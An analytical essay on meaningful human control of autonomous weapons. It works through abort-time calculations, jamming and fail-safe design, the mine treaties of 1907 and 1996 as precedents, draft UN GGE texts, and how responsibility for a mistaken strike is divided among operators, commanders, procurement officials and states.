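D = v(n + d + m + s).

Suppose a munition is diving at a radar at 100 metres per second when a bus pulls up. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the bus and 5 to decide to suspend the attack. The message takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition takes 1 second to respond. The munition travels 1,100 metres in those 11 seconds, so the operator can't save the bus if it arrives when the munition is closer than that. In a 2,000-metre dive, which lasts 20 seconds, the operator can save the bus only if it arrives in the first 9 seconds.

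The table shows how the result changes if one of the four times changes.

| Change to the example | Total time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 seconds | 1,100 m |
| Message arrives in 0.1 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 1,010 m |
| Operator pauses the attack after 1 second and decides later | 7 seconds | 700 m |
| Munition needs 3 seconds to steer clear | 13 seconds | 1,300 m |
| Operator is busy and notices after 30 seconds | 37 seconds | 3,700 m |

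A faster radio helps very little in this example because the operator accounts for 9 of the 11 seconds. A reversible pause helps much more. The biggest loss comes from an operator who is looking elsewhere. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists poor situational awareness among the reasons a person in control may fail to intervene correctly, and a rule that requires only an abort button does not improve that awareness.

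The time needed to reach a safe state depends on what counts as safe. Disarming a warhead may take a second, but a disarmed 50-kilogram munition travelling at 100 metres per second still has about as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at 80 kilometres per hour, so protecting the bus may require steering the munition away from it. If the munition can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it moves only 10 metres off course in one second but 90 metres in three, which is why the table allows 3 seconds for steering clear.

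Each of these figures is a single value for a time that varies. A tired operator may take twice as long as a fresh one, so an army that tests its weapons should plan for the slow cases rather than the average.

### Why the link fails where armies most want autonomy

All of this assumes that the operator can see the target and communicate with the weapon. Armies often make weapons autonomous because an enemy can cut the communications link.

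In the war in Ukraine, both armies have jammed drones so heavily that operators often lose the video feed or control before the drone reaches its target. Engineers have responded partly with drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Other drones carry software that locks on to a target the operator has chosen and steers the drone for the last stretch. Once jamming has cut the link to such a drone, nobody can order it to stop the attack.

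The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a predefined target, and the text of September 2026 also excludes systems whose users have determined the specific target. A suspension rule limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover these drones. The time without operator control is fairly short, since a drone that flies its last 500 metres at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds. But if its software may also select a different target once the link fails, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. This may be a small change for an army whose drones already carry the camera and recognition software.

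Jamming does not always block a link completely. If the operator's equipment repeats the stop order every second and each attempt has a 30% chance of getting through, the chance of success within k seconds is 1 − 0.7^k. Reaching 95% takes 9 seconds instead of 1, which lengthens the distance in the example to 1,900 metres. The real result may be worse, because the attempts are not independent. The link is likely to be weakest during the dive, because jammers are often close to what they protect and hills or buildings can block the signal as the munition descends.

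### What a weapon can do without a link

Designers can reverse the default so that the weapon needs a signal to continue an attack rather than a signal to stop it. A munition might need renewed permission every 30 seconds and hold its fire if none arrives. Jamming would then protect the target as well as any civilians near it. An enemy could defend a radar with a cheap jammer, so the munition would not serve an army that bought it to attack despite jamming.

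This objection is serious, but its strength depends on where the weapon is used. Over an empty stretch of sea, little is likely to change in ten minutes, so planners could reasonably let a weapon continue that long without contact. Over a town, operators who have lost contact with a munition cannot stop it when the bus arrives. The case for holding fire is much stronger there, even if the mission fails as a result.

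A munition that suspends its attack can circle until the link returns, but only while its fuel lasts. A reusable drone can fly home, but jammers often disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link, and flying straight back may reveal the crew's location. A single-use munition may be unable to land safely, so before launch planners would need to choose a place for it to crash, such as a lake or a field.

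A timer avoids most of these problems because it needs no signal and an enemy cannot jam it. But it cannot respond to events. If a munition has a 30-minute timer and a bus arrives beside the radar in the fifth minute, the munition can still strike in the sixth, with 24 minutes left on the timer. To react as quickly as the operator in the earlier example, the timer would have to expire 11 seconds after launch, which would leave the munition almost no time to search.

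### How "and/or" lets a timer replace a person

The "and/or" in the December 2025 draft would let a state choose a built-in timer and omit the operator's control. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation, so the measure, read literally, would allow a self-destruct timer set to 30 days.

Changing "and/or" to "and" would go too far, because it would require a self-destruct mechanism even on weapons that don't need one, such as a warship's anti-missile gun, which has a crew beside it. A better rule would require a human means of suspension whenever the weapon can be reached, and an automatic mechanism as well if the weapon can leave its operator's control. The ICRC's version, in which self-destruction is a fallback, is close to this.

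The ICRC also argues that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. On this reading, an army that relied on a timer could comply with the UN measure and still break Article 57, for example if it could have used a munition that operators could recall. This reading limits the harm that the measure's "and/or" might do, but only if somebody examines the choice of weapon.

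### False orders and unsafe places to stop

A channel that lets an operator stop a weapon may also let an enemy stop it. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war, and thinks they make the weapons less reliable than in peacetime. Encryption makes a false order harder to send, but it can also prevent a friendly unit without the key from stopping an attack when it sees a reason to.

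Designers can reduce the danger by having the channel accept only orders that restrict the attack, such as to stop or to search a smaller area. An intruder could then waste the munition but not give it a new target. India wanted the UN text to recognise redirecting a weapon as an alternative to deactivating it. Redirection could save lives when the munition needs somewhere safe to crash, but a channel that allows it is more dangerous if an enemy gains control.

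An enemy could send a false stop order to a defensive weapon. If this switched off a ship's anti-missile gun for 20 seconds, the crew might die. Requiring a second person to confirm every stop order would reduce this risk, but it would also delay genuine orders, including an order to spare an airliner. A direct control on board, with no radio link, avoids much of the problem. A treaty could therefore reasonably require a crewed gun to stop faster than a distant munition.

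If a weapon shuts down whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link, without knowing any code, and may also influence where it falls. A munition that loses power over a market can kill people even if it doesn't explode, and if it lands intact, a child might find the explosives in its warhead. Self-destruction in the air leaves less behind but scatters fragments over anyone below. The NATO pilot who steered a weapon away from a church in 1999 needed woods to steer it into as well as a control link. A rule should therefore require a weapon to stop in a way that minimises danger to civilians, not just to become inoperable.

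### The mine treaties of 1907 and 1996

States have twice set a time limit for mines to become harmless. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, as published by the U.S. State Department, covers naval mines that explode on contact. It forbids belligerents to lay unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after their user loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss.

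*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since its adoption, partly because it binds its parties only if every belligerent has joined. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which respond to a ship's magnetism or noise. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law. Drafters of a rule on autonomous weapons could avoid the convention's narrowness by referring to any loss of control, not just a failed radio link, so that the rule would also cover a broken fibre-optic cable or a crashed control station.

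Amended Protocol II limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all activated mines still functions as a mine after 120 days. States could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced.

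For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol gives no figures and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC also cites as a precedent, specifies equipment instead of a failure rate. Its ban exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, and meets other conditions.

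These precedents show that governments can agree on numbers for an automatic mechanism, but none of them sets a time for a human to react. They also show that a precise figure can still permit too much harm. A mine that reliably destroys itself on the thirtieth day can kill a child before then. Most states soon decided to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

### Putting figures on "rapid" and "timely"

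The 1907 Hague rule that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their operator's control allows too much time for aircraft. A munition flying at 100 metres per second covers 360 kilometres in an hour. Drafters could still measure a shorter limit from the loss of control. A treaty could forbid a weapon to begin a new engagement more than a set time after its last contact with the operator. The limit might be 30 seconds over a populated area and ten minutes over open sea. Engineers could build the limit into the software, and inspectors could test it by switching off the communications link.

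Requiring each army to measure the distance within which its weapon cannot be stopped, and to plan for it, would work better than setting a single maximum time for every stop order. A ten-second limit would be useless for a munition five seconds from impact and needlessly strict for a mine on an empty seabed. In the example, the operator cannot respond to anything that happens in the last 11 seconds, during which a bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres. If the warhead is dangerous within 50 metres, the operator should confirm that there is no traffic within about 200 metres of the radar before letting the munition pass the last point at which it can be stopped.

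This rule would define "timely" in a way testers can measure, and it would give armies a reason to build slower or more responsive munitions, because these would need a smaller area of clear ground. It would also answer Finland's objection that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. The rule would allow for such a point but require the operator to check the surroundings before the weapon reaches it. If jamming prevented the check, the weapon would have to break off the attack or rely on strict limits set in advance.

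Drafters could set a maximum failure rate, as the mine rules do, for example by requiring at least 95% of stop orders to take effect within the declared time, even under jamming. To show this with 95% confidence, an army would need about 59 independent trials without a failure. Proving the 1996 mine standard of one failure in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000. That many trials are feasible with cheap mines or in simulation, but not with live flights of expensive missiles. The value of the trials would also depend on how realistic the jamming was, and armies are reluctant to reveal what kinds of jamming defeat their weapons.

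The figures would have to differ between weapons and places, which makes them hard to negotiate. UNODA lists four workshops during the GGE's September 2026 session at which the UN's disarmament research institute took delegates through realistic scenarios for using autonomous weapons. Negotiators could start with a few such scenarios, agree on a time for each, and require armies to justify any departure from it.

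A munition that searches for hours needs a means to suspend its attack because far more can change in that time than during an artillery shell's flight, and its users do not know where it will strike. Military powers may object that nobody can recall a shell either, and the comparison is fair for a weapon that strikes within a minute of launch at a place its crew has just checked. A requirement could therefore exempt weapons that are active for less than, say, one minute, as long as they cannot be launched in long automatic series that add up to hours of attack.

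For other weapons, the treaty could require that an operator be able to suspend each engagement up to a declared last point. It could also require that a weapon that has lost contact for a set time start no new engagement and move to a state and place safe for civilians. Weapons that can leave their operator's control would have to have a timer as a backup. The American proposal of September 2026 would instead require suspension only "to the extent feasible". That phrase would excuse an army whose link failed unexpectedly, which is reasonable, but it might also excuse one that chose a munition with no link. Drafters could prevent this by applying the exception only to failures during an attack, not to the weapon's design.

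## Who bears the duty and who answers for a failure

When a munition that nobody can call back hits the wrong target, several people have usually contributed: the officials who bought it, the commander who sent it out, and the operator who was watching when it struck. A treaty that required time to deliberate and a means of suspending attacks could place those duties on any of these people or on the state they serve, and that choice determines whom a court or an inquiry can blame. ICRAC's conditions name a "commander (or operator)", the ICRC usually refers to users, and the UN list debated in September 2026 named nobody.

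### Who is able to carry out each duty

Operators cannot add a stop control to a weapon that lacks one, or lengthen the time between a picture appearing on the screen and the last moment for an abort. If a rule required them to deliberate sufficiently and the weapon allowed only eight seconds, they could comply only by thinking faster or refusing the task. The duties they can always perform are narrower: watching the screen, reporting a failed link, and using the stop control when there is reason to.

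The commander decides how many munitions each operator supervises, how large an area those munitions search, and whether to launch when the enemy is jamming. A duty on commanders to give operators enough time would cover these decisions. But commanders have to use the weapons their army supplies, and the demand for speed may come from higher up, as it reportedly did in Israel in October 2023.

Only the state controls all the relevant factors, including budgets, staffing, training and the choice of weapons. Treaties also bind states, so the December 2025 draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems sets out what "states should ensure". A duty placed on the state, however, doesn't require any particular official to act until the state turns it into orders and national law.

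The people who design and buy a weapon decide how long an abort order takes, what the operator sees, and what the weapon does when it loses contact. A note on UNODA's website about a SIPRI briefing describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact. A procurement officer can write a maximum delay into the contract, but an operator cannot add one years later. The GGE's December draft says that its measures "must be taken into account" in design and development, but does not specify who must do this.

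Some of the designers work for private companies, which a CCW protocol would not bind directly. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) asks who is responsible when privately designed systems shape the conditions for using force before anyone reaches the battlefield. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker for the group IHLYI asked states at the GGE on 2 September to consider the individual responsibility of people in the private sector who design, program, test or support autonomous weapons.

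It may be unclear who the operator is. The EJIL: Talk! post on the September 2026 definition describes networks in which one sensor detects a target, another component validates it and a third strikes it, with roles that may change with the circumstances. If each component has its own crew, a duty on "the operator" could fall on all of them or on none. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) places the duties on "human agents", who must control every individual attack and be able to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decisions. This rules out leaving the task to a machine, but the humans involved could still dispute which of them bears the duties.

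A treaty could avoid most of these problems by dividing the duties. The state would have to provide enough trained staff and a weapon that people can stop. The commander would have to allocate time for deliberation and refuse missions that left too little. The operator would have to use that time, and use the control to suspend an attack when needed.

### What criminal responsibility requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Unless the statute provides otherwise, a prosecutor must prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges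 have generally taken this to exclude recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk).

Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its most serious violations. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. A commander who knows that a munition often mistakes buses for army trucks and launches it beside a bus station might therefore be guilty under that standard but not under the Rome Statute. Someone who carelessly failed to read the munition's test report would be guilty under neither, though national military law can punish such neglect as dereliction of duty.

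Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A munition cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly believed the target was military has probably not committed one. Command responsibility therefore often does not cover a machine's unintended error, the situation in which people most often invoke it.

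### How state responsibility differs

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Intent generally matters only if the rule in question requires it. However, state responsibility carries no prison sentence, and the injured state may have no court that can hear its claim, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented.

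A state is also not responsible for every mistaken strike. If its forces took all feasible precautions and still hit a civilian vehicle, they may have broken no rule. If a treaty imposed the two proposed duties, to give operators sufficient time and a working means of suspending an attack, an injured state could prove a violation from the weapon's design and the staffing of the control room, without having to prove that the attack itself was unlawful.

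### Whether time and a veto make somebody answerable

Suppose an operator watches a truck for ten minutes, sees children climb into it, and does not use a veto to stop the strike. A prosecutor needs evidence that the operator knew about the children and chose to let the strike proceed, which was possible only because the operator had time to watch and a veto. If the operator had seen nothing or had no way to intervene, a crime would be much harder to prove. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This is broadly right about operators but too strong as a general claim, because a state can still owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled, and a commander can be guilty for launching it.

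An operator whose veto is only nominal is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators misread the situation and switched off the pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters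 and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She argues that they took the blame even though others had shaped what they could see and do.

Elish's more recent example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and only the driver received a criminal sentence.

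This objection applies to a veto that comes without time or information, and to rules that bind only the operator, but not to giving operators more time, which makes any blame fairer. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* ("Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems"), a paper by the Deutscher Bundestag's research service (2026), lists attribution of responsibility and effective means of intervention as separate criteria for human control. This separation is sensible because an army can easily satisfy the attribution criterion by writing an operator's name on a form, even if that operator has no effective means of intervening.

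### Replies that deny a responsibility gap

Sparrow thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an unpredictable weapon does, while the United States holds that the people who command, operate and review the weapon are already responsible. At the GGE, Mozambique said increased autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility, implying that states can prevent one.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons point out that human mistakes in war often go unpunished. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found violations of the law of armed conflict but concluded that they were not war crimes, because the crew did not know it was attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative discipline and none faced criminal charges. No autonomous weapon was involved, so if no one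 is convicted after an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target, autonomy is not necessarily the reason.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons. Bo disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not artificial intelligence causes them, will always leave accountability gaps. If Bo is right, poor accountability for human error is a reason to improve the law for both humans and machines, not to accept it for machines too.

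These replies refute the claim that nobody can ever be responsible, because the state remains responsible for its forces and someone decided to launch. They are weaker on whether anyone will face consequences in practice, since autonomy can spread the decisions behind a failure over more people and more years. A programmer, a tester, a procurement officer and a commander may each have taken a small risk that no court would call reckless, even if the risks together made a mistaken strike likely.

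### One strike under each version of the rule

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to find military trucks, and it selects a civilian truck of the same model. Its picture of the truck reaches the operator eight seconds before impact. The operator sees a family in the cab and presses the stop control after six seconds, which would have been just in time. But a jammer near the road is blocking orders to the munition, though not the picture it sends back, and the family dies.

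The commander had assigned the operator four munitions and knew that jamming had cut contact twice that morning. The procurement office had chosen a version that continues its attack after losing contact, although the manufacturer also offered one that breaks off. The manufacturer delivered what the contract specified. The table is based on the assumptions that a binding rule requires "sufficient time" and "a means of rapid suspension", and that eight seconds is not sufficient. The last two rows show existing law and the UN draft for comparison.

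| Who or what the rule binds | Time to deliberate | Means of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Breach only if the operator should have refused the task | No breach, because the operator gave the order |
| Commander | Breach, if fewer munitions or a smaller area would have given more time | Breach, for launching despite known jamming |
| State | Breach | Breach, unless the duty applies only where feasible |
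| Designers and buyers | Breach by whoever specified so short a warning | Breach by the procurement office; the manufacturer met its contract |
| Article 57 today | No separate duty | Operator complied; commander may have breached the duty to choose means carefully |
| UN draft of December 2025 | No provision | No breach, because the measure is a recommendation |

A rule that binds only the operator produces the worst result, because either nobody has broken it or the operator has, and the operator was the one person who tried to save the family. A rule that binds only the commander works in this case, but would fail if headquarters had fixed the number of munitions and concealed the jamming. The state's duty covers every variation of the case, which is the main reason to base a treaty on it.

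More time would have saved this family only if it had let the operator act before the jamming began. The state would still have breached the duty to provide time, but it could argue that this breach did not oblige it to pay compensation for the deaths, because the failed link caused them. A treaty with only the duty to deliberate might therefore give the victims very little.

Probably nobody would be criminally liable under the Rome Statute. The operator tried to stop the attack. The commander accepted a risk but did not mean to kill civilians or know that the munition would, and no subordinate committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict the commander if the evidence showed that the commander knew families used the road in trucks of that model. The procurement officials are even less likely to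 be convicted, since the Rome Statute normally punishes people who assist a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

### What the UN texts ask on accountability

The accountability section of the GGE's December 2025 draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It says states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. States "must" also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve IHL violations, and to act on the results.

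By contrast, the draft said only that states "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in the weapon's capabilities and limits, and it also only recommended timely deactivation. It thus required states to hold individuals accountable without requiring states to give them the means to avoid a failure, which risks the unfairness Elish describes. The wording on individual accountability was still under discussion on 2 September, when Ukraine proposed a small change to it.

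Governments disagreed more about the details than about the principle. The United Kingdom wanted training to cover the whole chain of command and control, especially weapon operators. Its wording would have covered the commander in the example, who needed to understand how jamming affects a veto. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law, which Turkey declined to acknowledge in its closing statement.

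The word "internal" would let an army investigate itself, and Peru said it could also accept "effective mechanisms" without that word. The trigger for reporting is also narrow. If the jammed munition had missed the truck, the army might have had no reason to report an incident, even though its means of suspension had failed in the same way.

The CCW already has a stronger precedent in Article 14 of Amended Protocol II, on mines. Like the December draft, and in almost the same words, it obliges states to take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations. It also requires penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol, and requires armed forces to issue instructions and train their personnel. Negotiators could copy these requirements into the draft.

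### Records of deliberation and stop orders

Without records, an inquiry into the strike on the truck could not distinguish an operator who pressed the stop control from one who froze. In both cases the munition hit the truck and sent no acknowledgement. Investigators would need a record of when the picture appeared, when the operator gave the order to stop, and the console's attempts to transmit it. The munition's own log would show whether the order arrived, but the explosion would probably destroy it, so the munition should send its log back continuously. The clocks also have to agree. If the console's clock is three seconds ahead of the munition's, an order sent after six seconds can look like one sent after nine, when it was too late.

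Deliberation is harder to prove. The log would have to include the images and warnings on the screen, what else the operator was handling, any request for more information, and a brief reason for the decision. Even with such a log, it is easier to show that an operator did not deliberate, for example because a file was open for only five seconds, than to show that the operator did.

The UN discussions on records mostly concerned the machine. The July 2026 draft called for traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC. On 2 September, the United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. It suggested referring only to explainability. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states "should retain records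 such as operational logs" sufficient to review how the weapons functioned. Their proposal would help establish whether the link failed, but it would not clearly cover what the operator saw or why the commander assigned four munitions to one person.

Records that cover only the operator would make it easier to blame the operator, so the same file should contain the commander's orders, the staffing plan, earlier reports of jamming, the test results, and the reasons for choosing that version of the munition. Because an army has a motive to lose an embarrassing file, the control room should automatically send a sealed copy to an authority outside the unit's chain of command. That authority could release the copy to a court while keeping technical secrets from the public.

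Investigators could also use the recorded images to test whether the operator deserved blame. They could show the same eight seconds to 20 trained operators who did not know the outcome and who each had three other munitions to watch. If 18 of them failed to notice the family in time, the original operator would have a strong defence, and investigators should turn to the people who designed the system and set the workload.
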